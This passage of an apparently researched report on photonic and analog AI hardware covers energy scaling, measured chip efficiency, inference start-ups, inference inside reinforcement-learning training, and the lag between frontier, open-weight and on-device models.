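Larger arrays also need less light per multiplication. Photons arrive at random, so a detector that expects 10,000 of them is typically off by about 100, or 1%. That error depends on the total number of photons at the detector. With 100 inputs, each has to supply 100 photons to reach that total, but with 10,000 inputs, each needs to supply only one. This is how an experiment can use less than one photon per multiplication and still get the right answer.

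In *Optical Transformers* (2023), Anderson, Ma and colleagues applied this reasoning to language models. They ran sample calculations from a small Transformer on a laboratory optical system, measured the errors and then simulated whole models with the same errors. The simulated models predicted text nearly as well as digital ones unless the noise was very high. From this, they estimate that well-engineered optical hardware could be 100 times as efficient as digital chips on the largest models of the time, and more than 8,000 times as efficient on models with a quadrillion weights. These are projections for hardware that nobody has built, but the projected advantage grows with model size, which counts against the edge-first forecast.

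Small devices run small models, whose layers may have too few inputs to fill a large array. An 8-billion-weight language model typically passes 4,096 numbers between its layers, which is enough to fill one, but the first layer of Meyer and colleagues' digit classifier takes only nine inputs at a time.

A photonic array in a small device would also be idle most of the time. A 64 × 64 array running at 1 billion cycles per second can do about 4 trillion MACs per second. A camera running ResNet-50 on 30 frames per second needs about 0.12 trillion, so the array would be busy 3% of the time. Between frames, the lasers and heaters would either stay on or have to settle again before the next frame, while an array of flash or phase-change memory can switch off.

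### What limits the size of an array

Not every cost shrinks as the array grows. Chaudhury and colleagues project that their design would need 204 femtojoules per MAC at a size of 64 and 88 at a size of 256. Their figures fit a simple formula:

energy per MAC = 9,850 / *N* + 50 femtojoules.

The first term covers the parts that a whole row shares. The second covers the small converter that holds each weight, and it sets a minimum for any array of this design, however large. A result of 88 femtojoules would still be lower than the H100's, though the test chip multiplied numbers of only 2 or 3 bits.

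The projection is also optimistic about heat. It allows 5 milliwatts of heating per output, even though the number of rings grows with the number of weights. If every weight needed 5 milliwatts, the minimum would be 2,500 femtojoules per MAC. Heating is a problem for other designs too. In *Delocalized Photonic Deep Learning on the Internet's Edge*, Sludds, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2022) found that each heater on their chip needed about 90 milliwatts to shift the light by half a wavelength. They cite heaters from the same process that need 25 milliwatts, and a modified type that needs about 1. A 64 × 64 interferometer mesh has around 4,096 phase settings, so its heaters could draw about 370, 100 or 4 watts, respectively. Mechanical shifters that need no power to hold their position would avoid the problem.

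Loss is another limit, particularly for meshes, where light passes through roughly 2*N* components in a row. If each component absorbed 2% of the light, about 7.5% would get through a mesh of size 64, about 0.6% through one of size 128, and about one part in a billion through one of size 512. Crossbars like Meyer and colleagues' avoid the long chain, but they must split each beam among all the outputs.

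Photonic processors also take up a lot of space. Physics World reports that each 128 × 128 core in a processor from the US company Lightmatter measures 14 by 24.96 millimetres, which is about 47 weights per square millimetre. The MEGATRON test chip stores 1.52 million weights in the same area. At Lightmatter's density, a 4,096 × 4,096 array would cover about a third of a square metre. Lightmatter's researchers say their architecture could reach 512 × 512 on one die, but at today's density that array would be more than six times too big to print in one piece, so the components would have to shrink a lot first. Experiments with larger arrays mostly send light through open space between displays and lenses, which is hard to fit in a phone.

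Finally, the 2/*N* rule assumes that a conversion takes the same energy in a large array as in a small one. But larger sums waste more of the output converter's range, as they do in electronic arrays, and quadrupling *N* wastes one more bit. If recovering that bit takes four times the energy per conversion, the whole saving on the output side disappears. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* describes amplifying the signal before converting it, which partly solves the problem but may cut off some of the largest values.

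Electronic analog arrays face the same tradeoff. IBM's 512 × 512 design spreads about 1,000 conversions over 262,144 multiplications, and voltage drop along the wires limits the array's size. But its cells are so small that a large array fits on a small chip, and a modest model can stay stored on it permanently. Photonic arrays run faster, so they can reuse each weight more often, but this mainly helps when work arrives constantly.

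### How the chips built so far perform

The measured chips are much less efficient than the scaling argument suggests. One of the smallest is *LightIN*, a programmable chip with a 4 × 4 mesh.

| Chip | Array | Energy per MAC |
|---|---|---|
| Chaudhury and colleagues | One weight | 9.9 picojoules |
| *LightIN* | 4 × 4 | 1.9 picojoules |
| Meyer and colleagues | 9 × 3 | 93 picojoules |
| Lightmatter | Four of 128 × 128 | 1.2–2.4 picojoules |
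| Nvidia H100, digital | — | 0.35 picojoules |

Meyer and colleagues' figure, equivalent to 0.022 TOPS per watt, is based on a projected power of 2.5 watts, nearly all of it for converters, amplifiers and other electronics. Nvidia's H200 delivers about 5.65 TOPS per watt. They expect efficiency to improve with size, because the amount of electronics grows with the number of channels, while the number of MACs grows with its square. If the power per channel stayed the same, the array would need roughly 1,200 inputs and 1,200 outputs to match the H200.

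The chip's accuracy was 98.1% on handwritten digits and 72.0% on only 400 pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. A single reading had an error of about 19%, and averaging four readings cut this to 11%, close to the halving expected from random noise. The chip holds 27 weights and takes 62 milliseconds to rewrite them. The CIFAR-10 network has about 212,000 weights, so loading them all once would take at least eight minutes, although each load can serve many pictures. Meyer and colleagues say that the control electronics cause most of this delay, so a better design could shorten it considerably.

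Lightmatter's processor is far more capable. It contains about a million photonic components and performs 65.5 trillion operations per second on 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light, or 0.82 TOPS per watt. Its four cores would reach that rate if they ran at 1 billion cycles per second and each MAC counted as one operation. The usual convention counts a MAC as two, so the efficiency may be nearer 1.6 TOPS per watt. The processor ran unmodified versions of the image classifier ResNet and the language model BERT. Liu and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 it kept 97.8% of the accuracy of a 32-bit digital version.

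At 1 picojoule per conversion, an array of size 128 should spend only 16 femtojoules per MAC on conversion. The real chip's total energy per MAC was at least 75 times that. Precision is probably part of the reason, since Lightmatter writes that the energy needed for photonic computation rises exponentially with the number of bits. Each of the million components also needs a circuit to keep it stable as the temperature changes.

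### What photonic companies sell

Lightmatter's announcement of this processor opens by saying that today's problem is connecting millions of chips, which the company is committed to solving. Its commercial focus is Passage, which carries data between chips as light. This is much easier for photonics than arithmetic. A link only has to distinguish ones from zeros, so noise that would spoil a multiplication usually does no harm. The signal needs only one conversion at each end, and the energy used barely depends on distance, whereas an electrical wire uses more as it gets longer. Lightmatter also says that moving data takes at least as much energy as computing.

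This fits Patel and Singh's expectation that photonics will first be useful for moving data inside data centres. It also complicates the forecast, because the same links connect the chips that train large models. Photonics could reach training clusters before edge devices, although it would carry the data and not do the arithmetic.

Lightelligence, another leading company, presented its PACE chip at about the same time as Lightmatter's processor, in Hua, Divita and colleagues (2025), *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency*. PACE has a 64 × 64 array and finishes a multiplication in 3 nanoseconds. Its main demonstration was an optimisation problem made up of many yes-or-no choices. Liu and colleagues, who work for the company, report that PACE solved it about 100 times faster than commercial GPUs. These problems suit the chip because the answer passes through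 the same matrix repeatedly, so delay matters more than precision. Microsoft researchers have also built an optical computer for both inference and optimisation, described in Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues (2025), *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*.

The German company Q.ANT launched its first product, a photonic processor inside a rack-mounted server, in November 2024. Optics and Photonics News' *Q.ANT Launches Photonic Processor* reports the company's claim that it is 30 times more energy-efficient than conventional chips. One argument for the claim is that an 8-bit multiplication takes 1,200 transistors but only one optical element. This comparison leaves out the converters, amplifiers and lasers, which use most of a photonic chip's energy. The public demonstration at the time was of handwritten digit recognition, which even very small digital networks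 do well. Q.ANT aimed the product at high-performance computing and data centres, so it supports the idea that unconventional hardware will be used first for inference, but not that it will be used first at the edge.

NeuraWave, from the US company Quantum Computing Inc., is the clearest attempt to sell photonic inference at the edge. Converge Digest's *QCi Launches NeuraWave Photonic Platform* describes it as a photonic reservoir computer. A reservoir is a fixed physical system that mixes each new input with the recent ones, and training adjusts only a simple final layer that reads the result. This design makes sense for optics because the photonic part never has to change. NeuraWave works well for signals that vary over time, such as machine vibrations, but cannot run an ordinary language model.

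NeuraWave is a plug-in card for a standard server slot, so "edge" here means a site such as a vehicle or telecoms facility, not a small device such as an earbud. When Quantum Computing Inc. put the card on sale in April 2026, it gave no price, customers or performance comparisons (Lagonsin, 2026, *Quantum Computing launches NeuraWave for edge AI inference*). In June, the company announced an order for five systems from Planck Dynamics, a Dutch-backed defence company that wants to process sensor data at the front line. The agreement could grow to 100 systems worth more than $10 million, but later orders depend on milestones and are not guaranteed.

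The five NeuraWave systems work out to roughly $100,000 each, while a module with Axelera's digital Metis chip costs less than $600. The sale is real, but five systems are well short of volume, so NeuraWave still belongs with the announced products.

### Signals that are already light or radio

The scaling argument assumes that every input starts as a digital number. A camera's input starts as light, and a chip that computes on it directly can leave out the input converters and much of the laser power. *All-analog photoelectronic chip for high-speed vision tasks* describes ACCEL, a chip that also avoids converting the signals to digital form before the final calculation. A patterned layer bends light from the scene so that different features fall on different photodiodes. The photodiodes' currents flow straight into an analog electronic circuit, which produces the answer in 72 nanoseconds.

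ACCEL reaches 4.6 quadrillion operations per second at 74.8 quadrillion per watt, which implies a power of about 60 milliwatts. This is nominally some 13,000 times as efficient as an H100. However, more than 99% of those operations happen in the patterned layer, which needs no power because it always performs the same calculation. Counted the same way, a lens would also perform a large number of operations. The accuracy results are more useful. ACCEL scored 85.5% on pictures of clothing in ten categories, and 82.0% on photographs in three categories, where guessing would score 33%. This could be enough to decide whether a larger processor should analyze a frame, which is the job Aspinity's analog chip does for sound.

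Cars are another possible market. Takai, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Versatile Photonic Encoding Platform with Selectable Back Ends for Automotive Edge Processing*, built a chip with 32 inputs, 17 detectors and a fixed optical part. They used it for classification, regression, analog-to-digital conversion and a communications task, adding a small processing step specific to each application after the detectors. Like the reservoir, the chip does not need to set and hold optical weights. One chip design could also serve several functions in a car. So far the result shows only that the approach is feasible.

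*Photonic neural field on a silicon chip* (2021) reports a chip that senses changes in the phase of incoming light without the reference beam usually needed. For radio, in *Photonics for AI*, Englund (2025) proposes moving part of the neural network into the analog circuits that already handle the wireless signal, which would avoid most of the conversions. *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025) calls for sensors that turn light, touch or magnetic fields directly into spikes, but presents this as a research goal.

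### Sending the weights as light

Netcast, the system that Sludds and colleagues introduced, deals with the memory problem by keeping the model off the device altogether. It works like this:

1. A server stores the weights and encodes them as pulses of light, with each row of the matrix on its own wavelength. It sends them all down one optical fibre.
2. The device has a single modulator, which dims every wavelength at once by an amount that represents the current input. This multiplies that input by one weight from every row.
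3. A filter separates the wavelengths, and a detector for each one adds up the light over the whole sequence of inputs.
4. The device reads each detector once at the end and gets one output per row.

With *N* rows and *M* inputs, the device performs *NM* multiplications using *M* input conversions and *N* output conversions. This is the same saving as in a large array, but there is no need to build or heat a large array on the device.

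Sludds and colleagues sent weights through 86 kilometres of installed fibre around Boston and classified 1,000 handwritten digits with 98.8% accuracy, compared with 98.7% for the same network on a digital computer. The network had only 100 neurons in each hidden layer, and a computer did the nonlinear steps. In other tests, the detectors needed about 40 attojoules (billionths of a billionth of a joule) of light per multiplication.

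The electronics would use far more energy than the light. For 100 rows and 100 inputs, Sludds and colleagues estimate that the device would need about 10 femtojoules per MAC, but the modulator and converters in their breakdown add up to about 30. Even at 30, a device with a 1-milliwatt budget could do 33 billion MACs per second, enough to run ResNet-50 on about eight images per second. This would be an excellent result for so little power, but it is an estimate from component figures and leaves out the digital steps and the memory for intermediate results.

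The server's energy use offsets much of the device's saving. The server has to convert and send every weight each time, at perhaps 2 picojoules per weight if it uses similar components. If only one device receives the weights, that is more energy per MAC than an H100 uses. If 100 devices share the same broadcast, the server's energy falls to about 20 femtojoules per MAC. The method therefore suits many identical devices that run the same model at the same time, such as cameras in a factory. Each device needs a fibre or a clear optical path to the server. Broadcasting to devices at different distances is also harder, because the wavelengths travel at slightly different speeds. Sludds and colleagues calculate that the method could work over more than 10 kilometres.

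Netcast would put inference on small devices without giving their owners the model. Sludds and colleagues add that if the server uses less than one photon per weight, neither the device nor an eavesdropper on the fibre can recover the individual weights. The company that owns the server could also stop sending the weights at any time.

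## Could success in inference carry these chips into data centres and training?

Analog chips have sold in large numbers only in earbuds, a very different market from data centres. Optimists expect sales in small markets to fund better chips that win larger markets, eventually including data centres and perhaps training. Graphics chips and Arm processors rose this way, but they had advantages that analog chips lack. Most new inference chips in data centres are digital and did not start out in small devices. Moving from inference to training has become easier, because chips built only to run models can now do much of the work of training them.

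### How a niche can lead to a larger market

The argument starts with buyers who accept a chip that is worse in most ways because it is much better at the one thing they need, such as saving battery power. Their purchases pay for the next design, the manufacturer learns to make the chip with fewer defects, and programmers write software for it because many people own one. After a few rounds, the chip is good enough for buyers who would have rejected the first version.

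Graphics chips are the best-known example. Nvidia launched the GeForce 256 in 1999 to draw the graphics in PC games, which takes similar calculations for huge numbers of pixels at once. In November 2006 it announced CUDA, which let programmers use its chips for other calculations that split up in the same way. Games largely paid for this. Nvidia's total revenue was about $3.1 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2007. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto used two GeForce gaming cards to train AlexNet, the image classifier that started the deep learning boom. Nvidia's data-centre revenue first passed its gaming revenue in mid-2020. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia reported total revenue of $57.0 billion, less than a tenth of it from games.

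Arm processors took longer to reach data centres. The British computer maker Acorn built the first one in 1985, and the design spread through mobile phones from the late 1990s because it used little power. By the 2010s nearly every smartphone had an Arm processor, but few servers did. Calxeda, a start-up that made Arm server chips, ran out of money in 2013. Qualcomm launched an Arm server chip in 2017 and abandoned it the next year. Arm broke through in November 2018, when Amazon introduced Graviton, an Arm chip it had designed for its own data centres. Amazon did not have to persuade anyone else to buy the chip, and it could use factories that phone makers had helped pay to develop. In 2025, Arm expected its designs to account for about half of the computing power shipped to the largest cloud companies that year.

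Both kinds of chip did exact digital arithmetic and could run a wide range of programs. Nvidia had not designed its gaming cards for neural networks, but the Toronto researchers could train one on them because the cards calculated with 32-bit numbers and CUDA let the researchers write their own code. Arm's phone and server chips came to share a 64-bit instruction set, so much of the software for one worked on the other.

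An analog earbud chip has neither advantage. It multiplies only approximately, so its maker adjusts the weights to compensate for its errors, and a researcher with a new use for it would have to redo much of that work. Revenue is also far smaller. If Witmem earns $5 per chip, which is only a guess, its roughly one million chips a year bring in $5 million. Nvidia's revenue was about 600 times that when it introduced CUDA.

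The best evidence that these chips could move from small devices into data centres is Microchip's flash technology. Witmem uses it in earbuds, and Mythic has licensed Microchip's memory cell for chips that it hopes to sell to data centres. Earbud sales could therefore help pay for part of Mythic's servers. But the memory cell already works fairly well, and making an earbud chip gives a company little practice with the converters and digital circuits that a server chip would also need.

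The two precedents are also a biased sample, because people remember the chips that made it into data centres. Digital signal processors, which clean up sound and radio signals, have gone into billions of phones since the 1990s. Although they are digital and programmable, they never became a major type of server processor.

### What NorthPole achieved in a server

IBM's digital NorthPole is an inference-only chip that has been measured in a server. Like an analog array, it keeps the weights next to the arithmetic, but its results are not evidence about analog noise.

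Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024), in *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, put 16 NorthPole cards in an ordinary 2U server, which is about 9 centimetres high. They ran a language model with 3 billion weights, which they made by cutting the design of an IBM coding model from 36 layers to 14 and training it from scratch. Each layer had its own card, the output layer took two, and each card passed its results to the next. The server produced 28,356 tokens per second while handling 28 users at once, each with a 1,024-token prompt and a reply of the same length.

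They also ran the model on four kinds of Nvidia GPU. The table gives results for single GPUs. The energy figures cover only the cards.

| Hardware | Users at once | Milliseconds per token | Tokens per second per card | Tokens per second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole (16 cards) | 28 | 0.99 | 1,772 | 42.2 |
| H100 | 1 | 2.46 | 406 | 0.58 |
| H100 | 16 | 4.78 | 3,347 | 4.8 |
| A100 | 64 | 20.1 | 3,190 | 8.0 |
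| L40S | 64 | 21.3 | 3,002 | 8.6 |
| L4 | 64 | 46.3 | 1,381 | 19.2 |

IBM's headline figure, that NorthPole was 72.7 times as energy-efficient as an H100, compares a NorthPole server with 28 users to an H100 with one, which leaves most of the GPU idle. With 16 users on the H100, the ratio falls to about 9. Against the L4, the most efficient GPU in the test, it is only 2.2, although the L4 took 47 times as long to produce each token. NorthPole was both fast and efficient, whereas GPUs trade speed for efficiency as more users share them.

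Several details of the test favour NorthPole. Appuswamy and colleagues assumed that each GPU drew the same power however many users it served, which probably makes the H100 serving one user look worse than it was. NorthPole also used 4 bits for nearly all the weights and activations, while the GPUs used 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, because the researchers knew of no GPU software that used 4 bits for both. They attribute the result mainly to fast on-chip memory and secondarily to precision. That is plausible, since memory speed usually limits text generation, but the test did not separate the two effects. Nvidia's newer Rubin GPUs have a 4-bit format, so repeating the test on them would probably show a smaller gap.

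The lower precision reduced accuracy only slightly. On a test of Python programming, the model scored 29.2% on NorthPole and 30.0% at full precision on a GPU. The model needed extra training on 8.5 billion tokens to reach 29.2%.

The rest of the server also uses power. DeBole and colleagues later measured six NorthPole servers at 10 kilowatts, or about 1.7 kilowatts each. The cards in the 2024 test together drew 672 watts. If the 2024 server used 1.7 kilowatts in total, and 16 L4 cards in the same server needed the same extra power, NorthPole's lead over the L4 would shrink from 2.2-fold to about 1.7-fold.

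A larger model reduced the advantage much more. DeBole and colleagues' 8-billion-weight model, which had 40 layers and used 8-bit activations, needed 84 cards. It produced about 9,550 tokens per second, or 114 per card, a sixteenth of the rate in the earlier test. The number of users stayed at 28 because the cards had no room for more users' data.

NorthPole still depended on GPUs for training. To make the 8-billion-weight model accurate at low precision, DeBole and colleagues fine-tuned it for two weeks on eight H100s. The NorthPole card was still a research prototype in late 2025, two years after IBM introduced the chip.

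### Straight to the data centre

Start-ups with digital inference chips have mostly ignored small devices and sold to data centres from the beginning. By late 2026, several had large contracts or backing from Nvidia.

Groq's chips keep their data in 500 megabytes of very fast on-chip memory. In December 2025, Nvidia paid $20 billion to license the technology and hired Groq's founder and president, according to CBINEWS's *英伟达专用推理加速器Groq 3 LPX全面投产，为AI智能体提速* (2026). Three months later, Nvidia (2026) included Groq racks in Vera Rubin, its new data-centre platform. In August, Nvidia (2026) announced that the product, Groq 3 LPX, was in full production, with the cloud company Nebius as its first customer.

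Groq 3 LPX works alongside GPUs. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* explains that the GPUs read the prompt and the Groq chips generate the reply. Generating the reply depends most on fast memory. The system produced 3,400 tokens per second running Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, with a context of 100,000 tokens. Nvidia says this is four times as fast as the nearest alternative, but StorageReview points out that its figure came from a private test system and the competing figures from services open to customers.

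Cerebras makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer, 58 times the size of the largest GPU. The company sells it for both training and inference, but inference now drives its growth. In June 2026, Cerebras (2026) described a deal worth more than $20 billion to supply OpenAI with 750 megawatts of computing, and a share offering that raised $6.4 billion. In August, Cerebras (2026) reported that its systems could run OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 750 tokens per second.

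Wheatley (2026) reports in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* that Cerebras had adjusted third-quarter revenue of $230.9 million, 70% more than a year earlier, and $26 billion of orders still to fill. Much of the backlog is from OpenAI. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026), revenue from cloud and other services grew by 265% to $141.9 million, while hardware sales fell to $68.9 million. Cerebras is still far smaller than Nvidia, whose revenue in the October 2025 quarter was about 250 times as large.

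Cerebras is also pairing its chips with AMD's GPUs. AMD (2026) announced in July that the two would work as one system, with the GPUs providing high throughput and the Cerebras chips generating tokens quickly. Cerebras expects the combination to increase throughput by up to five times.

d-Matrix, like Axelera, does its in-memory arithmetic digitally. In July, d-Matrix (2026) announced that the inference cloud Parasail would combine its accelerators with Nvidia hardware. The Information's *Nvidia to Invest in Chip Rival d-Matrix as Its Challengers Choose Partnership* cites three people with knowledge of Nvidia's plan to invest in the company. Positron, another maker of inference chips, raised $875 million in September, as Deutscher (2026), in *Chipmaker Positron nabs $875M to speed up inference with consumer-grade memory*, reports.

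These companies make analog chips less likely to move up into data centres, because they already offer the efficiency and speed that an analog newcomer would promise, and their chips use exact arithmetic. A single Positron funding round was seven times the size of the one Mythic announced in 2025.

The partnerships do suggest a place for analog or photonic chips. If data centres are willing to split a request between two kinds of processor, a third kind could process the prompt, where memory matters less. Peddie sees photonic chips in this role and compares one that draws 30 watts with a GPU that draws 700 to 1,000. He expects neither photonic nor neuromorphic chips to displace Nvidia before 2028. The photonic start-up Neurophos does not plan to ship its Tulkas T100 until that year.

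### Inference inside training

The boundary between inference and training has become less clear because of reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily after a model has learned to predict text. A round of training for a reasoning model goes roughly like this:

1. The model writes many answers to each of a set of problems.
2. A program or another model scores the answers, for example by running code to see whether it works.
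3. The training system works out how to change the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely, and updates them.
4. The system copies the new weights to the machines that write the answers, and the next round begins.

The first step is ordinary inference. Its share of the work depends on whether one counts operations or time. Generating a token takes one forward pass through the model. Learning from that token takes another forward pass and a backward pass, which together require about three times as much arithmetic as generating it. If the system learns from every answer once, generation is about a quarter of the arithmetic.

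But GPUs often generate text far below their peak speed, because they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. If they do arithmetic a tenth as fast during generation as during the update, generation takes 10 units of time and the update takes 3, so generation takes 77% of the time. Open-source projects report similar figures. The documentation of OpenRLHF, a software package for this kind of training, gives a share of about 80%, and FlashRL, a 2025 project, reported about 70% for a model with 32 billion weights. Leading AI companies seldom publish this share, which will vary with the length of the answers and the number of users sharing each chip.

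A chip that is good at inference could therefore speed up training without calculating gradients. If generation takes 75% of the time and a specialised chip does it four times as fast, the whole run takes 44% as long. Even an infinitely fast chip could not cut the time by more than three-quarters, because GPUs would still have to do the updates. Digital chips like Groq's can already be used this way.

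This would be harder for analog chips, because the update depends on how likely the model was to write each answer. Suppose the GPU calculates a 50% probability that the model chooses a certain word, but noise in the analog chip lowers this to 40%. The answers then come from a slightly different model than the one the GPU is training. The usual correction is to give the word 50/40, or 1.25, times its normal weight in the update.

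For a long answer, the system multiplies these corrections together. If each of 1,000 tokens is off by about 1% in a random direction, the errors mostly cancel and the combined correction is typically a factor of about 1.4. With 5% errors the factor is nearly 5, so a few answers that happen to get large corrections can dominate the update. Developers can limit the size of the corrections, but this makes the update slightly wrong.

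The chip also has to write the new weights into its arrays after every update. Flash cells could survive several thousand updates, but the chip would be idle while it set and checked millions of cells each time. Capacitor designs such as EnCharge's avoid the problem by holding the weights in ordinary digital memory cells. In either case, GPUs would keep the accurate copy of the weights and do the updates, so the chip would not have to make tiny changes to analog cells, which is difficult.

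### Memory, links and changing models

Memory capacity limits every chip that stores the model next to its arithmetic circuits. A rack of 256 Groq chips holds 128 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights at 4 bits each takes up 500 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill about four racks, and users' data would need more space.

That data can be large. While generating text, a language model keeps a record of every earlier token in the conversation, called the KV cache. In DeBole and colleagues' test, the 84 NorthPole cards could serve 28 users with 2,048 tokens each or 14 users with 4,096, about 57,000 tokens in either case. The whole installation therefore could not hold one conversation of 100,000 tokens, the length in Nvidia's Groq test. Analog arrays don't help, because the cache grows with every new token and storing it there would require constant rewriting.

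Chip companies are responding by adding denser memory. d-Matrix's second chip, Raptor, stacks memory underneath the processor (Knight, 2026, *Raptor chip stacks 3D DRAM to tackle inference memory limits*), while Positron uses the kind of memory found in consumer devices. An analog chip for large models would probably need something similar, which would remove part of its advantage.

Links between chips matter much more for training than for inference. NorthPole cards pass one another only 4,096 numbers per token, a few kilobytes, so an ordinary server connection is fast enough. In training, chips that work on different examples have to combine their gradients at every step. For a model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits, the gradients take up 16 gigabytes, millions of times as much as the NorthPole cards pass per token. A company that designed its cards for inference would have to add much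 faster links to sell them for training.

Even inference can strain the links when users want very fast replies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that its 72-GPU system "runs out of steam" at around 1,000 tokens per second per user, which is why the company turned to Groq. Peddie thinks the Groq technology will give Nvidia three to five years before memory limits force a more fundamental change.

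Chips also take years to design, while popular model designs can change within months. Xu and colleagues note that specialised chips lose efficiency when a model includes an operation they do not support, because another processor has to perform it and data has to move between the two. The risk is greater for an analog array, which can only multiply matrices, than for a GPU. But IBM's NorthPole ran language models well even though IBM did not design it for them, because most of the computation in these models is still matrix multiplication.

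Mixture-of-experts models are a recent example of this kind of change. They divide each layer into many parts, called experts, and use only a few for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses about 5 billion of its 117 billion weights at a time. DeBole and colleagues calculate that it would need 440 NorthPole cards, because every expert has to be in the cards' memory even when idle. A GPU can keep the experts in cheaper external memory. Analog flash would use almost no power to store idle experts, but its buyer would still pay for arrays that go unused for most tokens.

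## How much AI capability could run on widely distributed inference hardware?

Memory also limits the capability of the models that phones and laptops can run. New AI capabilities reach these devices after two delays. The first, now usually three to seven months, lasts until a developer releases an open-weight model that matches the best closed models, which outsiders can use only through their makers' servers. The second lasts until a developer fits similar abilities into a model small enough for the device. This delay is harder to measure, and it is longer for phones than for powerful home computers.

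### From closed models to open ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the first delay with an index that combines many tests. For each open model, it identified the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

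The result depends on the measurement date. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap will keep growing by a day each day until a better open model appears. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

Other measurements give longer delays. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity, based on GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own cybersecurity tests on two slightly older open models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months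 through most of 2025.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares nine public benchmarks with eight whose questions are secret. Open models trailed by four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the secret ones. Developers can tune a model for questions they have seen, so Raschka's estimate of three months is probably near the low end.

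A model six months behind can still do serious work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received them. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

The strongest open models are much too large for personal devices. Ergo has about a trillion weights, and Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, has 2.8 trillion. Within three days of K3's release, demand exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity, and the company stopped taking new subscribers. Publishing the weights lets other organisations host the model (Krywko, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*). At first, an open release of this size therefore mostly spreads capability from one company's data centres to those of other companies.

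### From open models to a personal device

In its latest estimate for personal hardware, from August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on one top gaming GPU, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B scored 53 on one index in July 2025, about eight months after the release of OpenAI's o1, which scored 52.

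That estimate covers both delays together. Open models of any size were about three months behind at the time, so fitting the capability onto one card added roughly three to nine months. Newer models suggest this step can be quick. *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* (Willison, 2026) reports that Alibaba's August 2026 model, with 27 billion weights, beat the company's closed Qwen 3.7-Plus on Alibaba's own benchmarks. In May, Qwen 3.7-Plus had been among Alibaba's strongest models of any size.

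If the 6-to-12-month estimate still holds, by June 2027 a gaming GPU should be able to run a model as good as Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. *能装最强AI的Mac，离我们还有多远？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, calls the idea of running Fable 5 on a personal device too optimistic for now. Ergo matched Fable 5's score in December, but it has about a trillion weights. A gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold perhaps 50 billion weights at 4 bits each, so developers would have to get the same performance from about a twentieth as many weights.

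Counting a gaming GPU as a personal device is generous, because an RTX 5090 can draw 575 watts. Models small enough for a phone lag further behind the frontier, and the size of the lag depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI's data include Hunyuan 4B, a Tencent model from August 2025 that would take up about 2 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. It scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, about the same as OpenAI's o1-mini from 11 months earlier. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many more subjects, it scored 52%, close to Claude 2.1 from more than 20 months earlier. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer.

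Small models are especially weak at remembering facts. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, reported results from a test that rewards correct answers and penalises made-up ones. MiniCPM5, from the Chinese lab OpenBMB, scored −2, although Artificial Analysis counts knowledge among its strengths. Qwen3.8 27B scored −6.

These weaknesses often don't matter for everyday questions. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) found that local models could answer 88.7% of real chat and reasoning questions that needed only one reply. Longer tasks, such as finding and fixing a bug in a large program, are much harder.

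### What sets the size limit

The weights have to fit in the device's memory, and the device has to read them quickly enough. At 4 bits, each weight takes half a byte. The table uses a phone that reads 77 gigabytes per second, as in Patel and Singh's example, and a laptop with Qualcomm's Snapdragon X2 Elite chip. According to 爱范儿, that chip reads 228 gigabytes per second and supports up to 128 gigabytes of memory. The table's speeds are upper limits for models that use every weight for every token.

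| Weights | Memory at 4 bits | Phone | Laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 22 tokens per second | 65 tokens per second |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | Does not fit | 6.5 tokens per second |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | Does not fit | Does not fit |

The KV cache, which holds the conversation so far, also needs memory. A 70-billion-weight model built like Meta's Llama 3.1 stores 163,840 numbers for every token it has read or written. At 16 bits each, a conversation of 16,000 tokens takes up about 5 gigabytes, and one of 128,000 takes up about 42, more than the weights. Artificial Analysis' *Consumer Inference Systems* allows for this in its phone tests, which include only models that fit within 8 gigabytes along with a conversation of about 8,000 tokens. The phones, an iPhone 17 Pro and a Galaxy S26 Ultra, have 12 gigabytes each.

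Faster arithmetic does not relax the limits set by memory bandwidth and memory capacity. At 80 TOPS, the Snapdragon chip could in principle produce 570 tokens per second with a model of 70 billion weights, but each token requires reading all the weights, and the chip's memory can deliver them only 6.5 times per second. Memory bandwidth also limits EnCharge's analog EN100 to about 10 tokens per second.

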